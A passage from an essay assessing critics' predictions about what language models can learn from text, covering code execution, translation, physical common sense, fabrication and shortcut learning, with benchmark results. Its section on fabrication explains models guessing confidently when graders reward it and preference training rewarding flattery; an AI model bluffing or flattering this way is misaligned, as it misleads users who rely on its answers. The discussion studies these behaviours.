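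The second of these objections is weaker now, because post-training has removed most of the need for coaxing, probably by bringing out abilities that the base model already had. Bender and Koller had also adjusted their prompts, and reported that the ones with Robinson and the survivalist gave the best results of those they tried.

Michael's first objection is much stronger, though it is partly unfair to the model. Most people have never met an angry bear either, and B would probably also repeat something he had read. But the thought experiment requires the emergency to be new to the octopus. The web is full of advice about bears, so GPT-3 was like an octopus that had listened to thousands of conversations about bear attacks. A was also asking for something more specific than safety advice: how to build a weapon out of the sticks in her hands.

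A proper test would have to recreate that situation. Researchers could remove every text about bear attacks from a model's training data, or invent an emergency that nobody has written about, with an odd set of available objects. Experts could then judge whether each answer would work, without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it. This would also deal with Bender and Koller's worry that readers supply the meaning themselves, because whether a weapon holds together doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the answer.

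Another experiment tested imitation, which is closer to what the octopus had learned to do. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write news articles and asked people to tell them apart from real ones. Participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Michael calls this a fairer test than asking for advice, since GPT-3 had learned to produce plausible web text. He also calls it very weak. The articles were short, nobody could ask follow-up questions, and the model didn't have to deal with anything new. Bender replied that people can do far more than write journalistic prose.

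The claim that GPT-2 couldn't help with the bear is *held and later overtaken*, if one accepts Branwen's judgement of GPT-3's answers. The wider claim, that any system trained only on form would be exposed when asked for this kind of help, is *undecided*. A recent large text-only base model would probably give good advice about the bear, and quite possibly about stranger emergencies, but advice on a familiar danger can't settle the wider claim.

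The coconut catapult is even harder to score. A might be happy with empty praise, so a reader's satisfaction isn't evidence either way. Bender and Koller claim that a network's internal representations are insufficient for building a catapult correctly. To test this, someone could send a text-only model plans with a deliberate fault, such as a rope that stops the arm from swinging, and build whatever it suggests. Until somebody does this, the catapult test is *undecided* too.

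### Running code in the head

Bender and Koller's Java test is narrower than people often assume, because the model gets no sample inputs or outputs for any program.

Researchers now measure something similar with *output prediction*. The tester shows a model a short function and an input, and the model has to write what the function returns without running it. For example:

```
def f(s):
    t = s.replace("a", "")
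    return t + str(len(t))

f("banana")
```

Removing every "a" from "banana" leaves "bnn", which has three letters, so the answer is "bnn3". Guessing would almost never produce this, and neither would picking a word that often appears near "banana".

Early results fit Bender and Koller's account very well, because models could write code but generally couldn't follow it. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google tested models with up to 137 billion parameters. The models could write many short programs from a description, but even the best ones were generally unable to predict what a given program would output, despite extra training on the task.

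*Show Your Work*, a paper by Maxwell Nye and colleagues from later that year, found that models did much better at running programs and adding long numbers when the researchers trained them to write down each intermediate step. A person would also struggle to trace a program with several loops without paper. The earlier models had therefore failed partly because they had to do many steps at once, which is different from not knowing the steps.

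CRUXEval, a benchmark that Alex Gu and colleagues published in 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Code Llama 34B, a base model that Meta had trained on text and code, predicted the output correctly 46% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81% when it reasoned in writing first. That score isn't direct evidence about the claim because GPT-4 had been through post-training, but later base models narrowed the gap. The base version of DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, scored 69.8%, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

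Code Llama's lower score is in some ways more useful because the model can't have memorised the answers. Meta released it before the benchmark existed. Gu and colleagues used Code Llama itself to write the functions, which may have made them more familiar to it than another programmer's code, but they got the correct outputs by running the functions. The model got nearly half of the outputs right, so it had learned a good deal about what Python does, but it still got more than half wrong on functions short enough for a programmer to trace by hand.

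None of these models met Bender and Koller's condition, because real code comes with examples of what it does. Besides unit tests, these include comments that give a function's result, tutorials that print the output under the program, and forum posts from people asking why they got 7 instead of 8. The claim is *undecided*, because the only way to test it as written is to train a new model on data with all of this removed, which would be hard to do thoroughly.

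Bender and Koller said that developers must equip a learner to interpret unit tests. This has proved wrong, because neither Code Llama nor Jin and Rinard's small network had such help.

It is harder to say whether the worked outputs count as grounding, but either answer somewhat weakens Bender and Koller's argument. If the outputs count, a system trained only to predict strings can be partly grounded, yet Bender and Koller define language models to include such systems and argue that they can't learn meaning from form. If the outputs don't count, a system can learn much of what programs do without any grounding.

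Bender and Koller's best option is probably to accept the first answer for code alone, since text can contain a program's output but not a piece of cheese. This reply is consistent and leaves their argument about English intact. But they could then no longer use Java to illustrate the general principle, and they chose Java because it was the simpler case.

The claim about unpaired photographs has held so far. No model trained only on text can count the dogs in a picture, and no model has learned to answer such questions from text and pictures with nothing connecting them. But researchers have matched small sets of words and images by shape, which suggests that the claim may not hold forever.

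### Translation without matching sentences

Translation is the only task for which Bender and Koller described a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. A model that had never seen matching sentences in two languages would have to translate as well as one trained on them. This result would not contradict their conclusion if accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

When Bender and Koller wrote this, the result seemed a long way off. The system they cited, by Guillaume Lample and colleagues (2018), was trained without any matching pairs of sentences. It scored 28.1 BLEU on a standard English-to-French test, while the best system trained on matching pairs scored 45.6. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a professional's.

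GPT-3 closed the gap in one direction of translation almost at once. OpenAI hadn't trained it to translate, and about 93% of its training text was in English. Brown and colleagues gave it a few examples in the prompt and compared its BLEU scores with the best supervised results they could find.

| Direction | GPT-3 | Best supervised result found |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
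| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |

Brown and colleagues warned that the supervised scores for translating French and German into English probably weren't the true state of the art, because few people competed on those tests. GPT-3's own scores may also have understated its ability. *GPT 3* cites later work which found that, for French, a plain "French: … / English:" prompt without examples beat the ten-example prompt, perhaps because GPT-3 treated the list of examples as a story to continue.

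The table shows that the model wrote English well and other languages less well, as one would expect from its training text. It isn't evidence that the model learned to translate without seeing matching sentences in two languages, because nobody had removed such sentences from the web pages in that text.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou and colleagues measured how many such sentences a model like this sees. They searched the 780 billion tokens Google used to train PaLM and found that 1.4% of the natural-language examples contained more than one language. The data included over 30 million translated sentence pairs that nobody had added on purpose, covering English and 44 other languages. To check the pairs' quality, the researchers used them to train ordinary translation systems, which did about as well as systems trained on the same amount of data from a standard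 collection.

The pairs also affected how PaLM translated. When the researchers' prompts labeled translations the way web pages do, PaLM's zero-shot translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares strings of characters. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Those trained without it translated substantially worse, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Matching sentences can therefore explain only part of the models' ability to translate, and perhaps a smaller part in the largest models, which were too expensive to retrain.

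Language models have since overtaken most specialised translation systems. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* reports the 2024 results of WMT, the field's main annual contest. Human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose chatbot model, among the best systems for most of the language pairs. This result doesn't meet Bender and Koller's condition either, because such models have seen many millions of translated sentences and have been through post-training.

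The translation claim is *undecided*, and the matching sentences raise the same difficulty as the unit tests. A French sentence next to its English translation is still only text, but the pair indicates to the learner that two expressions mean the same thing. If that counts as more than form, then the ordinary web already contained more than form before any language model was trained on it.

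## Predictions about physical common sense

People write down program outputs and translations, but other critics argued that much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down, so no amount of text could teach it. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

LeCun's objection to language models is that text carries too little information about the world. Unlike Bender and Koller, he doesn't start from a theory of meaning. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in January 2022 about the criticism that filling in missing words is "just statistics", he called such discussions pointless and said that intelligence might well be statistics of a particular kind.

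### What nobody writes down

In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", he said, so a machine trained on text is "never gonna learn about this", even if it is as powerful as a "GPT-5000". He compared hoping that it would learn this to the Cyc project, which had spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand.

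The premise about text is false, because physics textbooks discuss almost exactly this case. Friction can carry an object along with the surface beneath it as long as the surface's acceleration *a* satisfies

*a* ≤ μ*g*

where μ is the coefficient of static friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.4, the object stays in place up to about 3.9 m/s². Above that it slides, which is how a performer can whip a tablecloth out from under the plates. A textbook reader could therefore give a better answer than LeCun's.

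A system might infer the fact without textbooks, from stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee. Othello-GPT learned the colours of discs from game records that don't include colour. Even if nobody states the fact outright, text could still contain indirect evidence about tables, and LeCun needed to show that it doesn't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled this kind of question easily a year after LeCun's prediction. His report is informal, and the model had been through post-training. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a more useful example because they had an early version of GPT-4 that couldn't process images. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book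 in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top of them. Few people have probably written about that combination of objects. But this is a single example, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

Results from larger tests of base models are more mixed. In PIQA, a benchmark by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, the model chooses which of two ways to do a task, such as separating an egg yolk with a plastic bottle, would work. GPT-3 scored 81.0% without being shown any examples, compared with about 95% for people and 50% for guessing. Its developers found that some of the questions' source web pages were in the training data, though they suspected this had made little difference. More than four years later, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 scored only 84.7%. PIQA's questions came from how-to instructions, so they favour the kind of knowledge that people do write down.

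EWoK, a 2024 benchmark by Anna Ivanova and colleagues, comes closer to LeCun's example. In one question, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left. The model has to rate it more plausible that the piano is now on his right than on his left. The best of 20 open models got about 80% of the questions right, and people got about 95%. The models did well on social interactions and badly on spatial relations. Text therefore does contain such facts, but they are not easy to learn from it, at least for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

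LeCun has since said that language models answer questions about things like gravity by regurgitating what developers fine-tuned them on. When GPT-4 solved his puzzle about a row of gears in March 2023, he suspected that it had been trained on the puzzle and proposed a new one with seven gears in a ring, each engaged with its neighbours. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can turn. GPT-4 reportedly got this wrong at first, then right when a user added that the question came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. Changing the puzzle was a fair response, but a model that solves the changed version isn't merely repeating the answer to the old one.

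LeCun's prediction about the table has failed. A system trained mainly on text can learn this sort of fact, and his reason for thinking otherwise was wrong. But the scores on PIQA and EWoK suggest that such a system knows less about objects than a person does.

A later prediction of LeCun's held up better. TheWrap's *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* describes him holding up a sheet of paper with both hands and predicting that ChatGPT wouldn't know what would happen if he let go with one. ChatGPT answered that the paper would tilt or rotate towards the hand that had let go, but it moved towards the hand still holding it. The written question left out how he was holding the paper, which he and his audience could see, but the answer was still wrong. LeCun said he could come up with "a huge stack of similar situations" that no text describes. He is probably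 right, but a model doesn't need a description of every situation if it can generalise from others.

LeCun set out his wider view in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. Noema magazine published it in August 2022, soon after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Browning and LeCun argue that the problem is language itself. They reject a long-standing assumption among philosophers and scientists that knowing something means having the right sentence in mind, which would imply that a system that masters sentences has mastered knowledge. They grant that language models have some understanding, but say it will always be shallow and never come close to the "full-bodied thinking" that people do.

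The essay is right that people know things they can't put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. But failing to ride a bicycle is different from giving bad answers about bicycles, and the essay doesn't specify how bad a system's answers must be if its understanding is shallow. Its claim about full-bodied thinking is therefore not a prediction. The essay does suggest that text-only systems will do worst at tasks that depend most on skill, which would be easier to test with robots than with questions.

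### Trick questions for GPT-3

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but had never inferred anything about the world from them. The subtitle of their article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, describes the model as having "no idea what it's talking about".

OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all the tests. In one, someone absentmindedly adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top half.

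Of the 157 tests, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless", because they had tried the questions on a game powered by GPT-3 beforehand and dropped those it answered well. Most questions also appear twice, with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. On the table question, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart under the other setting, and they counted this as a success. They marked some answers harshly. They failed one in which a diner without a spoon borrows a neighbour's, because nobody does this in a restaurant, although that is a matter of manners and not physical reasoning.

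GPT-3's successes count against the critics' stronger claim. Given a prompt in which someone stirred coffee with a pen, it wrote that the coffee was too hot and the pen began to melt. Given one in which a sparrow had nested on a sack of flour, it wrote that the baker had to wait for the eggs to hatch. These answers don't prove that GPT-3 had a model of kitchens, but they make it hard to maintain that it had learned nothing about the world.

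Three later reruns show how much the choice of questions matters:

| Rerun | Model | Questions | Success | Flawed or questionable | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, 2022 | GPT-3, newer version | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | GPT-3, newer version | 80, nearly the whole set | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| LessWrong user, 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 that earlier models had failed | 15 | 0 | 0 |

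Alexander argued in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that critics keep finding tasks a model fails and declaring that those tasks require true intelligence, and that the next, larger model then succeeds. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that he had tested only questions that earlier models had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They had found some decline. Given a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020, but the 2022 version gave five.

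Their objection is strong. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random, it will get about half of its failed questions right on a second try, even if it hasn't changed at all. Alexander's four out of six is therefore weak evidence of progress. Over the whole set, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance. Davis and Marcus did find that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and strayed off topic less.

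GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15 is too high to explain this way. However, the user who ran the test for *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* also marked the answers, and the questions had been online for years. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on them. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had raised a similar suspicion about an earlier model. Another commenter pointed out that the published copies mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers, which wouldn't teach a model the right ones. A third tried altered versions of a couple of questions and reported that GPT-4 did just as well.

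Marcus had already accepted that particular examples would be fixed, but he replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the general problems with physical, social and other kinds of reasoning remained. He also offered a bet, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *GPT-4*, that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures in physical reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. They could win that bet against a very good system, since one that made mistakes on only 1% of questions would still get about five wrong out of 500. Marcus also predicted that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical world would "still be unreliable", a forecast he repeats in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*. Neither the bet nor the forecast specified an error rate.

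By late 2024, Davis and Marcus agreed that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes. Their essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* lists new ones, such as a model's claim that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. Their 2020 findings about GPT-3's mistakes *held and were later overtaken* by newer models. The claim that GPT-3 never inferred anything about the world *failed*, and some of their own evidence contradicted it. Their forecast that physical reasoning would stay unreliable *held* for GPT-4 and its immediate successors.

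Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and David Bender tested GPT-3 with nonsensical questions. Hofstadter reported in *The Economist* in June 2022 that when they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words, and he called it "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

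His questions show that GPT-3 would play along with nonsense, but not why. It might have been unable to tell that the questions were absurd, or it might have treated them as an invitation to be absurd. A LessWrong post from the same month, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, tested this by telling GPT-3 to answer sensible questions normally and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then largely separated the two. So it had information about which questions made sense but didn't use it unless asked, which is hard to reconcile with Hofstadter's explanation. His observation about its behaviour *held and was later overtaken*, since later chatbots usually point out that nobody can walk across the Channel.

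Hofstadter became much less dismissive. In an interview published in June 2023, he said it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse, and that he expected AI to eclipse humans soon. He had believed that deep thought required loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and had never imagined that a network that passes signals in only one direction could produce it. His reaction is evidence of how far the systems had exceeded an expert's expectations, but it doesn't show that they understand anything. He didn't become an enthusiast, either. Just over a week later, he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

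### An orange, a baseball and a banana

Yonatan Bisk, who led the work on PIQA, also led *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), a more general argument about what text leaves out, written with 11 colleagues. The paper sorts learners into five levels, which it calls *world scopes*, according to what they can learn from. It illustrates the first four with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

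| World scope | What the learner has | What it could know about the orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A modest collection of text | That people can hold all three objects |
| 2. Internet | Most of the written web | That oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Images, sound and other sensory data | Roughly how easily each object deforms |
| 4. Embodiment | A body that acts on things | How much force each object needs, and that the answer depends on the purpose |
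| 5. Social | Interaction with people | No separate answer |

According to the paper, a learner at the second level, which is limited to web text, is unlikely to capture how firm objects are, what their surfaces feel like or how their sizes compare, because people seldom describe these things in enough detail.

The claim about size looks wrong, because the official size of a baseball and the typical size of an orange are easy to find in print. The claims about firmness and texture are undecided. Text-only models matched people's ratings less well for sensory features than for other features, but further training on some of those ratings improved their predictions a great deal.

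Bisk and colleagues also doubted that adding orders of magnitude more text and hardware was the way forward. Scaling up text worked far better than they expected. But developers then added images, human feedback and tools, roughly as the paper recommended, so the success of current systems doesn't show that either side was right about what text alone could do.

The paper's most useful idea may be its test for whether a learner belongs at a higher level. A system isn't learning from perception if it could do the task without perceiving anything. Many later models would fail this test on some tasks, including the robot model that didn't use a visual tag because the written instruction contained the same information.

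### Answering questions, predicting video and moving things

Many models that had never made GPT-3's mistakes wrongly answered a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them recommended walking. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, got it right in all ten attempts. Only about 72% of 10,000 people surveyed answered correctly.

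This failure supports Marcus's view better than LeCun's. All of those models could surely explain that washing a car requires a car. They had the information but didn't use it, probably because so much text advises people to walk short distances. More video wouldn't obviously help with that.

LeCun had explained to Fridman that prediction was harder for video than for text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every way a scene might continue. He proposed predicting an abstract representation of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

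Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025). They used pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Their model, V-JEPA, was trained to predict representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. They measured how far V-JEPA's predictions differed from what happened next, and counted a pair as correct if the difference was larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA got about 98% of pairs right on one benchmark, IntPhys. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that also took video, did little better than chance.

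That result is good evidence for LeCun's positive proposal, but it didn't extend to harder scenes. On IntPhys 2, which Meta released in June 2025 with more complex and varied videos, most of the models tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored nearly perfectly. A model can therefore detect simple violations of physics without understanding objects nearly as well as a person does.

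AI-generated videos can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. Saman Motamed and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere gave eight video models the start of filmed experiments and compared their continuations with the real footage. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between two films of the same experiment, the best model scored 29.5% and OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, even though Sora's videos looked the most realistic. These results are for models from early 2025, and video generation has improved quickly since.

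Controlling a robot is closer to the skills Browning and LeCun had in mind. In June 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move a cup, the system predicted the results of different actions and chose the ones predicted to come closest to a picture of the goal. Moving a cup on a table is a very modest task, but the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts in laboratories where nobody had collected training data.

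Other developers have built robot controllers on models that learned from text and images. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. LeCun had often used a household task as his example. According to Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023), he said that AI couldn't learn to load a dishwasher as a child could. He repeated the point in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, comparing computers with a ten-year-old who clears the table. In January 2026, the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes, and said that no human was controlling it.

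The dishwasher claim is undecided. A video selected by a company doesn't show how often the robot breaks a plate. LeCun was also talking about how quickly a child learns the task, and Figure's robot needed a large amount of training data. These robots aren't direct evidence about what can be learned from text, because all of them also learned from images and recorded movements.

### LeCun's position in 2026

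LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build systems that learn world models from video and other sensory data. He still rejects the idea that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A language model's correct answer about a table does not refute this view, and he doesn't deny that the models are useful.

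His main argument is still about the amount of information. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun argues that the child has seen far more information in that time than all the text on the internet contains. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, a figure he has used, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, receives the same amount, so the comparison doesn't favour the child by much, if at all. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of what a learner can use, because a child may look at the same wall for an hour, while writers mostly record what they think is worth saying. LeCun replies that repetition is what allows a system to learn by prediction. That is reasonable, but it means the number of bytes matters less than their structure. Children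 born blind also learn that objects on a table move with it, so vision can't be the only way to acquire this knowledge, although touch and movement may serve the same purpose.

At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that the current kind of language model would last another three to five years, after which nobody in their right mind would use one as the central component of an AI system. The prediction will fail if the leading systems are still built around language models in about January 2030. It will be hard to score if developers combine language models with the world models he favours.

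## Warnings about fabrication, brittleness and misplaced trust

Critics also warned that, in everyday use, language models would make things up and fail when a familiar problem changed slightly, and that people would trust them too much. These warnings have held up better than the predictions about arithmetic and tables, though critics who correctly predicted that a failure would last may still have been wrong about its cause.

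### Fabricated answers

The "stochastic parrots" paper warned in 2021 that readers would take fluent text at face value. Gary Marcus forecast in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still often make things up fluently. He was right, and later models do it too.

How often they do it depends on the questions and on whether the model is willing to decline. SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions that its makers chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on it:

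| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model got no more questions right, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer more than half the time. Most users ask easier questions than these, so 26% isn't a general rate of fabrication.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce fabrication. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on a task with strict constraints, and graded each item as accurate, partly wrong or completely fabricated. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2's accurate items rose from 140 to 166, but its complete fabrications also rose by 35%, and Gemini's doubled. Strict constraints may encourage a model to invent something that fits, so these results don't show what happens in ordinary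 use.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain fabrication without appealing to meaning. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument begins with pretraining. Imagine a test made up of true statements from the training text and an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, which someone has to sort. A language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability, and a tester can count those above a certain threshold as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce falsehoods:

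err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model produces a false statement, and err_sort is its error rate on the sorting test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and they argue it is small after pretraining.

For birthdays, |V| / |E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nothing in a person's name indicates the date, so a model can't tell true from false statements about birthdays it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model could avoid error by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be useless at predicting text, which is what pretraining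 rewards.

Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that graders deduct points for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and should decline.

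The SimpleQA results depend heavily on how answers are graded. Under the usual grading, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of one point per mistake, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks. But the mathematics doesn't depend on who did it, and it applies to any system that fits its output to a body of text, whether or not it generates one word at a time. It also explains some of the pattern of errors. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title and year for Kalai's dissertation, and the theory predicts errors on obscure, arbitrary facts like these.

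Lack of grounding explains the same errors less well. A person with a lifetime of sensory experience doesn't know Kalai's birthday either, and neither would a robot with cameras. But the person would probably admit it, and a good explanation has to show why models don't. Changing what developers reward seems to change how readily models admit ignorance. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison accept images, so image input didn't stop o4-mini from guessing and can't explain the difference between the two.

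A critic can reply that a system built to produce plausible text has no concern for truth. Kalai and colleagues' account of grading is compatible with this, since a model doesn't learn concern for truth from a test that never penalizes bluffing. The critics therefore described the behaviour well, but they lack evidence that linking words to things would fix it.

Some mistakes don't fit the birthday example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one, which can be found by counting, without having memorised it. They attribute such errors to the model representing the problem badly. A likely reason here is that the model receives tokens rather than letters.

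*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for measuring how reliable users find a model, summarises two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible input. Their definition counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, so presumably even an honest refusal would qualify. The proof also doesn't limit how rare mistakes could become on the questions people ask. The second explanation is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training on their preferences can reward a model for flattery. This gives critics some support, because it is another way ratings can depart from the facts.

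The warning about fabrication has remained accurate through 2026. A mixture of missing information and bad incentives best explains why models fabricate, and this explanation doesn't require a theory of meaning.

### From BERT's shortcuts to base 9

In 2019, BERT scored 77% on a test that asked which of two unstated assumptions would support an argument, only three points below untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that it relied on words such as "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. As Bender and Koller noted, BERT's accuracy fell to chance once Niven and Kao made this cue useless by adding negated versions of the questions.

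The linguist Thomas McCoy and colleagues found another shortcut that year. BERT tended to classify one sentence as following from another if they shared their words. For example, it would classify "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor". On questions designed to defeat this shortcut, it did much worse than chance.

These findings made it reasonable to suspect later successes too. But the researchers had trained BERT on the datasets that contained the cues, and models usually learn to use cues that raise their scores. GPT-3 and its successors didn't need this kind of training for each task, so testers instead looked for dependence on the usual version of a task.

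In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks but kept the method of solving them the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 got every two-digit addition right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to work step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

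GPT-4 could give the next number in base 9 for 90% of the numbers the researchers tried, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests it had partly learned procedures for the versions it had seen most.

However, with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, and they note that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too. They suspect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks when rushed but would manage them with enough time, though they didn't test this.

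One of their tasks is closer to the grounding debate. They used compass directions to describe where three objects were in a room, then asked for the objects' coordinates. GPT-4 placed all three correctly 98% of the time with the normal directions. Swapping north and south reduced this to 71%, and rotating the whole compass by 180 degrees reduced it to 9%, although GPT-4 could still correctly state which way each direction now pointed. In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, GPT-3 had done equally well in the normal and rotated worlds. The difference may be that GPT-3's prompt included examples from the rotated world, while GPT-4's gave only a rule. Google's PaLM-2 scored 91% with the reversed compass, so GPT-4's result doesn't show a general limit on language models.

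### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict such failures from the way models learn. Models learn by predicting the next word from the previous ones (autoregression). The researchers reasoned that a system trained to predict web text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

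They tested this with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web.

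GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages with likely answers and 13% of those with unlikely ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53% when the answer was unlikely. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears more often in text.

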